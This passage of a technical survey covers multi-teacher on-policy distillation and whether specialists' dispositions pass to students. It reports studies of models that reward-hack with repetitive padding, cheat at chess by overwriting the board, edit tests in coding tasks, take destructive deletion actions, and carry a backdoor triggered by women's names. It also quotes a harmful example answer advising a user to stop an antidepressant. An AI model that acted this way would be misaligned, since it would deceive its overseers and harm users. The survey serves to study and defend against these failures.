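Training can also fail outright while its loss curve looks normal. Cui and colleagues reproduced a failure that Li and colleagues had reported, using Qwen3-4B as the teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter base model as the student. They tested the models on AIME with a limit of about 8,200 tokens per answer.

| | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Cut off at the limit | Severely repetitive |
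|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Accuracy rose and the recovery rate is 27%, but almost every answer ran on until it reached the length limit. A developer who looked only at the first two measures would miss this and see a modest success.

To find the cause, the team collected answers from the student before training and ranked them by the average advantage each teacher's scores gave them. With the successful teacher from the pass@k tests, answers near the top were shorter and more often correct. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, they were longer, more repetitive and almost never correct. Qwen3-4B hardly ever writes such text itself, so a teacher's own answers are a poor guide to how well it will score a student's.

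The student learned these preferences thoroughly. During training, the answers that scored highest under the teacher became far more likely relative to those that scored lowest, and this gap grew much more than in the successful run. Cui and colleagues therefore describe the collapse as reward hacking, in which training raises a score that no longer measures quality.

Repetition probably scores well because it is easy to predict. Suppose the student gives each ordinary token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.2, for an advantage of −0.92. Once a sentence has repeated several times, both models give the next repeated token a high probability, say 0.97 for the student and 0.99 for the teacher, for an advantage of +0.02. An answer with 1,000 ordinary tokens averages −0.92, but adding 7,000 repeated tokens at the end raises the average to −0.10. Training makes the ordinary tokens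 less likely but barely changes the probability of the repeated ones.

Wang and colleagues describe the same padding effect and its opposite. In one of their runs, the student learned to write a conventional opening such as "We are given the problem" and then stop. The teacher gave the opening favourable scores, and stopping there avoided the reasoning steps where the student's advantages would have turned negative. In both failures, the average advantage rose while accuracy fell.

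Cui and colleagues tried two remedies with the same teacher. Excluding answers that reached the length limit from the training loss raised average accuracy on four competition tests from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about a tenth of the answers still contributed to training. Starting from a fine-tuned student that rarely wrote repetitive text gave 16.4%, but that student was already better at mathematics. With larger teachers, excluding the cut-off answers added 0.5 points in one case and 2.6 in the other. All these students were small, and the remedies address only long and repetitive answers.

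### Checking the teacher's scores against the outcome

Where a program can check the answer, a developer can look for such failures directly. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, compare the average advantage of each rollout with its result. Their method, RA-OPD, trains on a rollout only if the two agree:

| | Average advantage positive | Average advantage negative |
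|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Keep | Drop |
| Wrong answer | Drop | Keep |

The filter needs no extra rollouts or scoring passes. Uni-OPD, an earlier method, compares correct and wrong answers to the same question, so it needs several attempts per question and cannot help when they are all correct or all wrong.

Gan and colleagues used one 8-billion-parameter teacher to train students with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. The table gives averages over seven tests. Pass@k uses 32 attempts on four of the tests and 8 on the other three.

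| | 4B, single attempt | 4B, pass@k | 8B, single attempt | 8B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.8 | 41.7 | 26.3 | 47.6 |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 40.7 | 55.7 | 44.3 | 57.7 |
| Uni-OPD | 41.7 | 56.8 | 45.2 | 58.5 |
| RA-OPD | 45.9 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 61.6 |

RA-OPD improved both measures, so it gained accuracy without losing variety at these numbers of attempts. Plain distillation also beat the starting model on pass@k here. This is consistent with the other studies, because 32 attempts are too few for the starting model to catch up.

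The filter considers only the sign of the average, so it would keep the looping answer in the example above, which is wrong and averages −0.10. It is probably also more likely to drop correct answers than wrong ones. Even good answers often have a negative average, because the total advantage, averaged over all of the student's rollouts, equals minus the reverse KL and can never be positive. Gan and colleagues used only one teacher at a time. The method also needs answers that a program can check, so for creative writing or conduct towards users, a developer would need human ratings or another model's judgement instead.

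### Does loss build up over repeated rounds?

Developers keep improving their models, so they may train new specialists from a combined model, combine those, and repeat the process. Small losses could then add up. If a skill without a specialist lost 2% of its score in every round, it would lose nearly 10% over five rounds.

An early method of this kind, *Progress & Compress* by Schwarz and colleagues (2018), was designed to prevent such forgetting. One network learns a new task with access to the features of a second network, which stores everything learned so far. The method then distils the first network into the second and moves on to the next task. During distillation, a penalty called elastic weight consolidation makes it costly to change parameters that mattered for earlier tasks:

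$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j-\theta_j^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $F_j$ estimates the importance of parameter $j$ from the Fisher matrix, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty replaces the old teachers. The self-teacher in Kuaishou's recipe has a similar purpose but protects the model's outputs instead of its parameters.

For MOPD, Ma and colleagues' second round, with new specialists in mathematics and instruction following only, gives some evidence.

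| | First combined model | New specialists | Second combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 51.5 | 54.3 | 53.4 |
| AIME 2026 | 65.3 | 65.5 | 64.9 |
| IFBench | 77.9 | 81.5 | 79.8 |
| IFEval | 93.8 | 95.7 | 95.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50.4 | – | 50.2 |
| Average recovery | 0.937 | 1.030 | 0.986 |

The last row compares every model with the original specialists. The new specialists raised the figure by 0.093, but the second combined model raised it by only 0.049, so the second round kept about half of the new gain. Software engineering, which had no new specialist, fell by 0.2 points, which is well within chance, so the experiment shows no forgetting there. However, it covers only one extra round and doesn't test skills outside the three domains, where losses would be most likely to build up unnoticed.

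Kuaishou's refinement stage had a less favourable result, though it added no new specialists. When the team merged all six specialists back into the combined model and distilled again for ten updates, recovery fell from 91.3% to 88.7%. Merging in only the general-reasoning specialist raised general reasoning to its specialist's score, but domain reasoning, whose specialist was not used as a teacher again, fell from 100.2% of its specialist's score to 96.6%. Another round can evidently undo part of the last one, so a developer should repeat the first round's tests after every later round.

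### A measurement checklist

| What to measure | How | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Each skill | Scores in points for the starting model, specialist and combined model, with both averages and the weakest skill | High pooled recovery with one skill below the starting model |
| Earlier losses | The same tests on the original public or pretrained model, and on the merged model if training began from one | A gain over one baseline but a loss against another |
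| Skills without a specialist | A fixed set of general tests that no specialist trained for | A fall larger than the average gain |
| Chance variation | Repeated training runs, and errors calculated for recovery rates as well as scores | A difference between methods smaller than the spread between runs |
| Variety | Pass@k up to at least 256 attempts, equal for all models | The starting model overtakes the combined one |
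| New solutions | Problems that the combined model solves and no specialist does, checked by hand | A recovery rate above 100% with no such problems |
| Calibration | Expected calibration error for each domain, for the specialists too | Confidence rises faster than accuracy |
| Form of the answers | Length, share cut off at the limit, and repetition, at every checkpoint | Answers that grow or shrink steadily while the loss looks normal |
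| The teacher's scores | Average advantage of correct and wrong rollouts, and a reading of the highest-scoring ones, before training | Long, repetitive or unfinished answers at the top |
| Repeated rounds | All of the above, against the first model as well as the latest | Small falls in the same direction in every round |

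## Whether a specialist's dispositions pass to the student

If a specialist has learned to cheat on programming tests, a student distilled from it on programming prompts can learn to cheat from visible examples in the data. In recent experiments, students have also acquired such habits from distillation data with no visible connection to them.

### How specialists acquire dispositions

Training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then endorsed AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny in answer to unrelated questions. Reinforcement learning can also make a model misaligned, meaning that it acts against the interests or intentions of the people it is supposed to serve. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from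 Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found broader misalignment in models that had learned to cheat their graders. Most specialists are trained by reinforcement learning against automatic graders, so this is the more likely route to misalignment for them.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured where such misalignment spreads. They fine-tuned a separate model on harmful answers for each of the 12 combinations of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). One such answer told a user who felt well after nine months on an antidepressant to simply stop taking it. Another AI model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, judged the models' answers and counted one as misaligned if it was both harmful and coherent. Misalignment spread easily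 between subjects but less easily between kinds of request.

The team also trained a small model on an invented language, where they could control how well it learned each task. Misalignment spread further from tasks the model had learned well. If the same holds for real language models, specialists are a particular concern because they are trained to do their tasks well. However, the experiment covered only six invented tasks.

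### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can pass from teacher to student through data that seems unrelated to it. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except numbers and separators from the output, then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on what remained. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than before. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through numbers, code and written reasoning.

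Transfer failed when the teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same for a skill in *Beyond Owls*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count the letters in a text, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at letter counting. A student from a different model family, Nemotron-3-Nano, went from 9.8% to 9.5%, although it reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly.

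The signal that passes a teacher's trait to the student seems to lie in a few tokens of the training text. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) looked for tokens where teachers with different traits would make different predictions. When they left those tokens out of the training loss, the student no longer picked up the trait.

### Why a shared starting point matters

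Cloud and colleagues also proved that, if a teacher and student start with the same parameters, a small enough step of imitation cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts. The approximation that Liu and colleagues used to analyse merging shows why. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters and $\theta_0+\Delta$ the teacher's. For any set of prompts with Fisher matrix $F$, the mismatch between student and teacher is about

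$$\frac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_0-\Delta)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta_0-\Delta)$$

One training step from $\theta_0$ with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the student's parameters by $\eta F\Delta$. The dot product of this change with the teacher's own change is

$$\eta\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta \ge 0$$

because a Fisher matrix never makes such a product negative. If the teacher's change was itself one small step that lowered some training loss, the student's step lowers that loss too, or leaves it the same. This holds even if the student never sees the task on which the teacher trained.

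Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its tendency to cheat is $2a+b$, and its output on a harmless prompt is $a-b$. Training raises the teacher's tendency to cheat, and each student then learns only to match the teacher's output on the harmless prompt.

| | $a$, $b$ | Harmless output | Tendency to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 2, 1 | 1 | 5 |
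| Student from the shared start, after training | 0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Student from another start, before training | 1, −2 | 3 | 0 |
| The same student, after training | 0, −1 | 1 | −1 |

Both students end up producing the teacher's harmless output. Neither tended to cheat before, but the first now cheats a little and the second has shifted away from cheating.

The theorem determines the direction of the first step but not how far the student goes. The first student acquired only a tenth of the teacher's tendency, and $\Delta^\top F\Delta$ can be close to zero if the teacher's changes barely affect its responses to the prompts. Real training also takes many steps. Still, developers prefer same-origin specialists for MOPD because they are easier to learn from, and those are the specialists the theorem applies to.

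### Misaligned teachers and harmless prompts

Askin and colleagues ran the closest test so far of whether this matters for on-policy distillation. They used three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The teachers were copies of these models fine-tuned on the harmful answers, and every student started from the original, well-behaved version. The 240 distillation prompts covered 29 topics, from cooking to law, and did not come from the teachers' harmful training data.

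The team compared fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, soft-label distillation on the same answers, and on-policy distillation from one teacher using the single-token loss from MOPD. The on-policy student never trained on text the teacher had written.

In the first two methods, the team kept only the teacher answers that Gemini rated as clearly safe and coherent. They then tested the students on all 12 combinations of subject and request. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over the 12 teachers for each model.

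| Model | Teacher | Fine-tuning | Soft-label distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 39.7 | 38.9 |

On-policy students gave misaligned answers 78% to 79% as often as their teachers, and fine-tuned students 54% to 57% as often. The first two methods used the same text, so the teacher's probabilities must account for most of the difference between them. With on-policy distillation, misalignment was still rising in the third pass through the prompts, whereas with the other two methods it had levelled off by the second. A short trial run of on-policy distillation could therefore underestimate the final rate of misalignment.

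The team had Gemini remove the student's harmful answers during training, before the student could learn from them. This tested whether the teacher was shifting the student's behaviour by encouraging harmful answers that the student occasionally wrote by chance. The filter discarded 15% to 20% of the student's answers but made almost no difference. The final rates for Llama, OLMo and Qwen were 39.6%, 33.8% and 37.6% with the filter, and 39.3%, 34.4% and 36.8% without it. The teacher evidently shifted the student's behaviour through its scores on acceptable text.

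Even much cruder scores can do this. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a student write five number sequences for each prompt. A judge model then scored each sequence $y$ by

$$\log p_{\text{biased}}(y) - \log p_{\text{neutral}}(y)$$

where the biased version of the judge had instructions to love a certain animal. This resembles the advantage in MOPD, with the neutral judge in place of the student. The student never saw the scores. It learned only which sequence ranked highest and which lowest, yet its preference for cats or lions rose compared with a control. Swapping the labels lowered the preference. The effect was weak for pandas, and the experiment used a single 7-billion-parameter model.

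### What the teacher and the data each contribute

In fine-tuning, the teacher both writes the text and sets the target, so it is hard to know whether the text or the target passes on the trait. Distillation on probabilities separates the two, because one model can write the text while another supplies the target probabilities.

Askin and colleagues used this to combine two Qwen3-14B models, one misaligned in medical tutoring and the other in summarising texts about sport. Each model served as the teacher, first with its own answers as the text and then with the other model's. The table shows the percentage of the students' answers that were misaligned on two kinds of request, and the average over four kinds.

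| Teacher | Author of the text | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 25.8 | 52.8 |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5 | 26.5 | 51.7 |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5 | 24.5 | 16.4 |

The pattern of results depended heavily on the teacher and very little on who wrote the text. An aligned teacher could undo misalignment even when the training text was harmful. Distilling the original Llama model into a misaligned copy of itself, using some of the same answers that had made the copy misaligned, reduced the copy's misalignment rate from 75.3% to 3.3%.

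The choice of prompts affected how much misalignment passed. The team replaced the 240 general prompts with 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The Llama students now trained on six times as many answers per pass and made twice as many updates in total. The four teachers in the table had an average rate of 83.3%, compared with 6.7% for the starting model.

| Method | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
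|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Soft-label distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The recovery-rate formula also applies to bad behaviour. On-policy distillation recovered 79% of the teachers' added misalignment with general prompts and 23% with mathematics. The teacher's differences from the student probably show up in fewer places in mathematics. But even students trained only on mathematics gave harmful answers more than three times as often as the starting model.

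In a smaller run, the team replaced the teacher's solutions with the reference solutions supplied with 2,000 of the problems. Soft-label distillation then gave a rate of 21.8%, compared with 28.0% with the teacher's own solutions. This is some of the strongest evidence in the paper. Gemini's filter might have missed slightly slanted advice in the teachers' answers, but a reference solution to an algebra problem contains no advice, so the trait must have passed through the teacher's probabilities.

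The teachers were extreme cases. Developers would notice a specialist that gave harmful answers half the time, and Askin and colleagues did not test teachers with a milder or rarer fault. They also used only one teacher for each student.

### A backdoor and a habit of cheating at chess

Loving owls and giving harmful advice are simple traits that a short instruction can also produce. Dubiński and colleagues tested more complicated traits, including a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The model then continued lists of numbers, and the student learned to match the model's probabilities for the number tokens.

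The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of the prompts with women's names. Three students did so on an average of 23.5%, with a range of 15.0% to 38.8%. They also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with women's names that the teachers had not trained on. The students never did so on prompts with men's names or no name, so a developer who tested only those prompts would miss this behavior.

In another experiment, a 27-billion-parameter model played chess against a strong program and could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The team found a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal values, that made it try to cheat in nearly every game. The steered model then wrote 100,000 number sequences.

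| Model | Games with attempted cheating | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Steered teacher | Nearly all | 90.6% |
| Students of the steered teacher, average of three | 58.3% | 43.2% |
| Starting model | 10.9% | – |
| Students of other teachers | At most 7.3% | – |

The other teachers were the unsteered model and models steered in random directions, so training on numbers does not by itself cause cheating. Each student played only 64 games, but the three had similar rates of 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0%.

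Students picked up much more from the teacher's probabilities than from its written tokens alone. In the chess experiment and the main backdoor experiment, the students learned from the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. The backdoor also passed through written tokens alone, but that took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17.0%. In a third experiment, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, while one trained on the teacher's written tokens explained none. MOPD also gives the student the teacher's probabilities, though single-token MOPD supplies only one at each position.

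### Agents that learn to delete

Agents can do more direct damage because they act through software tools. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks that called for deleting a file, record or account. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for 60 safe tasks, such as producing a report. The researchers discarded every plan that contained a word such as "remove" or named a destructive tool, and fine-tuned students on the rest.

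The students were tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where they could delete something or choose a reversible action. In one version the student only stated a plan, and in the other it used simulated tools, could investigate first, and saw the results. Of the two control teachers, one had been trained on random harmless tasks and the other on the original 150 tasks with reversible actions in place of deletion.

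| Model | First action destructive, plan only | Simulated episodes that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The controls show that part of the first result did not come from the teacher's habit. All three teachers wrote short plans that immediately committed to one action, and their students copied this style and so sometimes deleted things they would otherwise have examined. Most of this effect disappeared once the agents could investigate, but the deleting teacher's students still destroyed things about three times as often as the reversible-action teacher's students and six times as often as the random-task teacher's.

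The results varied greatly between training runs. Three students of the same type chose a destructive action first on 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of tasks. Their general abilities hardly changed, and they scored within three points of the starting model on two knowledge tests and one mathematics test. They also nearly always obeyed an explicit instruction not to delete.

It is less clear how the habit passed. The word filter removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, so which tasks survived may have carried information. However, the habit also passed in larger models, where the filter removed little. Some of the habit also passed between model families. Qwen students of a Llama teacher chose a destructive action first on 25.5% of tasks, compared with 16.2% for their starting model, though one of three runs fell well below that baseline. The training text was about tools and files, so students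 could have learned part of the habit from what the text said, which would not require sharing a starting model with the teacher.

Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to delete only after a trigger phrase, and its students did not learn the rule. Dubiński and colleagues did transfer a backdoor, but they used the teacher's probabilities and tens of thousands of examples, whereas Dang's students learned from at most a few hundred written plans.

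### Learning from a teacher's wrong answers

Distilling ordinary skills also transfers more than correct answers. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,000 mathematics problems that two teachers both solved and another 7,000 that both got wrong, then used on-policy distillation on each set. The table shows the change in the student's average score, in points, over six mathematics competitions.

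| Student | Teacher | Problems both teachers solved | Problems both teachers got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | Same model after reinforcement learning | +4.4 | +6.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | Larger model from the same training process | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Larger model after reinforcement learning | +13.4 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Larger model without it | +0.2 | +1.2 |

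When teachers had extra reinforcement learning, their students improved as much from problems the teachers had failed as from those the teachers had solved. Each teacher attempted each problem only once, so some failures may have been bad luck, but bad luck can hardly explain the equal gains.

Yang and colleagues argue that the student learns a way of reasoning, especially where to consider alternatives. A model's entropy is high at these points. They measured how closely the student's entropy tracks the teacher's over a rollout, and found that this correlation increased during successful distillation but hardly changed in runs that failed. When they adjusted a weak teacher's entropy to rise and fall where a good teacher's did, without changing how the weak teacher ranked tokens, its student improved.

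The experiments cover only mathematics and small models, but they suggest a limit to methods such as that of He and colleagues, which uses a teacher for a question only if that teacher answered it correctly. Developers can infer little from a correct answer about the reasoning habits the student will copy along with it.

### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, make the main objection to these findings. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It freezes each large matrix of parameters $W_0$ and learns a small addition to it:

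$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition, and the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Nief and colleagues repeated the number experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at many ranks. The original model named a cat in 9.5% of its answers. After training on numbers from a cat-loving teacher, students named a cat in 10.7% of answers at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256. The rank with the strongest effect varied by animal, but the effect generally rose and then fell as rank increased, and it disappeared when the team trained all the parameters.

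The effect also depended on the context. The rank-8 student had trained with Qwen's standard opening instructions, which name the model, and without them its rate fell from 39.0% to 2.6%. When the team switched the adapters on only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect remained. These students seem to have learned to associate the animal with text that appeared in both training and testing, which is a much more fragile change than a new disposition.

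All the positive results above come from training with LoRA, except those in which Cloud and colleagues trained OpenAI's models through a service whose method is not public.

| Study | Trait | What the student learned from | LoRA rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues, open models | Animal preferences | Written numbers | 8 |
| Askin and colleagues | Misalignment | Written answers or probabilities | 32 |
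| Dubiński and colleagues, backdoor | French after a woman's name | Probabilities for numbers | 8 |
| Dubiński and colleagues, chess | Cheating | Probabilities for numbers | 32 |
| Dang and colleagues | Deleting | Written plans | 16 |

The objection is serious, because no row in this table matches the conditions of a developer who trains all of a large model's parameters. However, Nief and colleagues tested only harmless preferences passed on through written numbers. They found almost no effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where Askin and colleagues found strong transfer of misalignment. The chess students were also less sensitive to context, since they trained on numbers with step-by-step reasoning switched off and then cheated in a game with it switched on.

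The theorem does not depend on LoRA either. It predicts that the student will move somewhat towards the teacher when all the student's parameters can change, though perhaps too little to notice. A decisive test would distil a misaligned teacher's probabilities into a student while training all of the student's parameters. For now, there is strong evidence that a disposition can pass on-policy with LoRA, but the size of the effect under full training is uncertain.

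### One teacher among several

Another difference from these experiments is that MOPD has several teachers, and the theorem does not cover a step that combines them. Corrections from the other specialists may push the student towards or away from any one specialist's trait.

Liu and colleagues' approximation can be used to estimate how much of a specialist's unwanted habit passes to the student. Suppose a parameter that controls the habit is 1 in one specialist and 0 in three others, and all four domains count equally. If the prompts in every domain are equally sensitive to the parameter, the student ends at the average, 0.25, so the other specialists dilute the habit. If only the first specialist's prompts are sensitive to it, the student ends at 1, because the other specialists' scores don't depend on the parameter.

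Askin and colleagues' results suggest that both cases occur. General prompts revealed much of a teacher's misalignment, so a conversation specialist could do a lot to counteract another specialist's bad habit. Mathematics problems revealed less, so a mathematics specialist would probably do less to counteract it. Other specialists would do the least against a habit confined to one domain, such as editing tests in programming tasks, because routing sends all the prompts in that domain to the specialist that has the habit.

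## Screening the specialists and testing the combined model

In MOPD, each specialist scores the student only on the prompts routed to it. Suppose a coding specialist edits the tests when its program fails, while a conversation specialist admits its mistakes. A student that cheats in coding and is honest in conversation matches both specialists exactly, so its loss is zero. But the loss doesn't constrain how the student behaves on a spreadsheet task that neither specialist has scored.

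A developer therefore has to test whether the student keeps each specialist's tendency within that specialist's domain or spreads it to other domains, which may happen because all the domains train the same parameters. Both outcomes have occurred in students of a single teacher. The habit of answering in French after a woman's name remained limited to prompts with that trigger, but students that Askin and colleagues distilled only on mathematics problems gave more harmful answers about medicine and sport. Tests in ordinary conversation can catch a tendency that spreads, but they will miss cheating that happens only in code.

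### A compromised teacher alongside a safe one

One experiment combined a safe teacher with a compromised one. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on database queries mixed with 1,500 harmful answers, as an attacker might by tampering with a training set. The student began as a copy of this compromised model. The original, safe model supervised it on harmful prompts, and a frozen copy of the compromised model supervised it on database prompts.

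The team also tried a clean database teacher, which had never seen the harmful answers, and no database teacher at all.

| Model | Database queries correct | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 18.6% |
| Compromised | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| Student of the safe and compromised teachers | 60.7% | 20.1% |
| Student of the safe teacher and a clean database teacher | 69.2% | 25.3% |
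| Student of the safe teacher only | 56.3% | 23.0% |

Replacing the compromised teacher with a clean one improved the database queries but did not reduce the harmful answers. However, the student started out compromised, and its database teacher was a copy of that starting point, so the database prompts could preserve the harmful behavior but not introduce it. Also, despite its name, the algorithm trains on text from a dataset, not on the student's own rollouts. There appears to be no published experiment in which one misaligned specialist and several clean ones teach a clean student by MOPD, with tests in every domain.

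The safe teacher's influence depended on the chat template, the fixed text and markers that separate the user's words from the model's. When the attack and the repair both used Llama's own template, harmful answers in that template fell from 62.1% to 2.4%. When the safe teacher supervised the same kind of request in a minimal template instead, the same amount of data reduced them only to 35.6%, and more than four times as much data still left them at 26.0%.

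The students repaired in Llama's own template answered 19.7% of harmful requests when the team tested them in the minimal template. The original model had answered 18.6% of those requests before any attack, so nearly all of the remaining harm was already there. Guo and colleagues nevertheless treat the 19.7% as a sign that the repair was superficial.

### Testing every model in every domain

A full test needs the same prompts for the starting checkpoint, every specialist and the student:

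1. **Screen the specialists before they teach.** Test each one in all the domains, not just its own.
2. **Choose a clean baseline.** Use the checkpoint from before the student saw any specialist's output or weights. Beam's student, for example, had already been through fine-tuning on text from both of its specialists when MOPD began, so a comparison across MOPD alone would miss anything it picked up from that text.
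3. **Test the student everywhere.** Include domains without a specialist, prompts that mix two domains, and more than one template.
4. **Look for the source of any increase.** Replace the suspected specialist with a clean one and distil again, as Guo and colleagues did with their database teacher.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how often each model cheats when a task gives it the chance. It includes two possible students of the same specialists.

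| Task | Starting checkpoint | Coding specialist | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1% | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| Spreadsheets, taught by an office specialist | 2% | 12% | 2% | 8% |
| Laboratory reports, no specialist | 3% | 13% | 3% | 10% |

The recovery-rate formula gives the share of the habit that came across. In coding, it is the same for both students:

$$\frac{18-1}{20-1} = 89\%$$

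For spreadsheets, the share is zero for student A and (8 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 60%, for student B. For laboratory reports, it is zero for A and 70% for B. Student A cheats only in code, while student B has learned a general habit of cheating, and a coding test can't reveal this difference.

The calculation also requires the coding specialist's results outside coding. If that specialist cheated on only 2% of spreadsheets, the same rate as the starting checkpoint, the denominator would be zero. Any increase in the student's cheating on spreadsheets would then have to come from another specialist or from the way the training combined the specialists.

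With 500 spreadsheet tasks, student B's increase of six points has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Rare habits are harder to find. A specialist that cheats once in a thousand tasks has a 61% chance of not cheating in a 500-task screen. If a model shows no cheating in $n$ tasks, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$, or 0.6% for 500 tasks.

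The prompts must also leave room for bad behaviour. Askin and colleagues had an AI judge rate how easily each prompt would allow a harmful but coherent answer. An open question about a risky investment leaves plenty of room, while a request to summarise a passage of mathematics leaves little. After harmful fine-tuning, models gave more misaligned answers to the prompts with higher ratings. A coding task in which the model can't edit the tests would therefore reveal little about whether it would do so given the chance. Screening should also cover several kinds of request, because misalignment spreads less easily between kinds of request than between subjects.

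A bad habit may also come from the student's own starting checkpoint. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) fine-tuned six models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on safety reasoning written by other models. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some harmful answers. A student's token probabilities were closer to its starting model's on the harmful answers than on the safe ones, which suggests that the harmful behavior was left over from before the training.

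The same students were inconsistent. Many prompts that had produced a harmful answer in one attempt produced safe answers in more than half of eight attempts. A test with one answer per prompt can therefore estimate the average rate of harmful answers, but it does not reliably show which prompts are dangerous. Pathmanathan and Huang also used the link to the starting model to reduce harmful answers. From each set of eight answers, they picked the one whose internal values least resembled the starting model's. This lowered the rate of harmful answers by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test, but also lowered scores by 8% in mathematics and 11% in general knowledge.

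### Specialists in safety and conduct

Some developers use specialists to teach the combined model good conduct as well as skills. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes twelve specialists: three for reasoning, five for agents and tools, and four for preference and alignment (instruction following, human preference, safety, and abstention). The system sends each prompt to only one specialist, so the safety specialist never scores a coding prompt.

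Beam has just two specialists, but some kinds of task use both. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the system draws a teacher at random for each rollout, with these probabilities:

| Prompts | Agentic specialist | Alignment specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, coding, search | 100% | 0% |
| Mixed data for general tool use | 60% | 40% |
| Instruction following, long documents | 50% | 50% |
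| Conversation, abstention, safety | 0% | 100% |

While training the alignment specialist, Beam's team found that it had begun to ask unnecessary questions. In some training tasks, a simulated user left out information that the model had to ask for, and the habit of asking spread to other conversations. It became less common after the team added one grader that penalised unneeded content, such as follow-up questions, and another that penalised withholding an answer. This kind of problem is easier to fix before distillation, when only one specialist has to change.

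The student fully acquired one desired disposition from the alignment specialist, which was to abstain when unsure. The alignment specialist had trained on factual questions that gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing was better than abstaining only if the model was more likely to be right than wrong. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge and of knowing when to abstain, the agentic specialist scored 0.2, the alignment specialist 10.7 and the student 11.3. The result does not show whether the student also abstains on hard science problems, where the agentic specialist was its only teacher.

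Refusals passed on less completely. The report gives the final model's results on an internal safety test and the relative change at each stage. If each change is relative to the stage before, and all the figures come from the same version of the test, the earlier rates were roughly these:

| Model | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment specialist after fine-tuning | 85.9% | 82.9% |
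| Alignment specialist after reinforcement learning | 93.0% | 74.2% |
| Student after MOPD | 88.9% | 81.5% |

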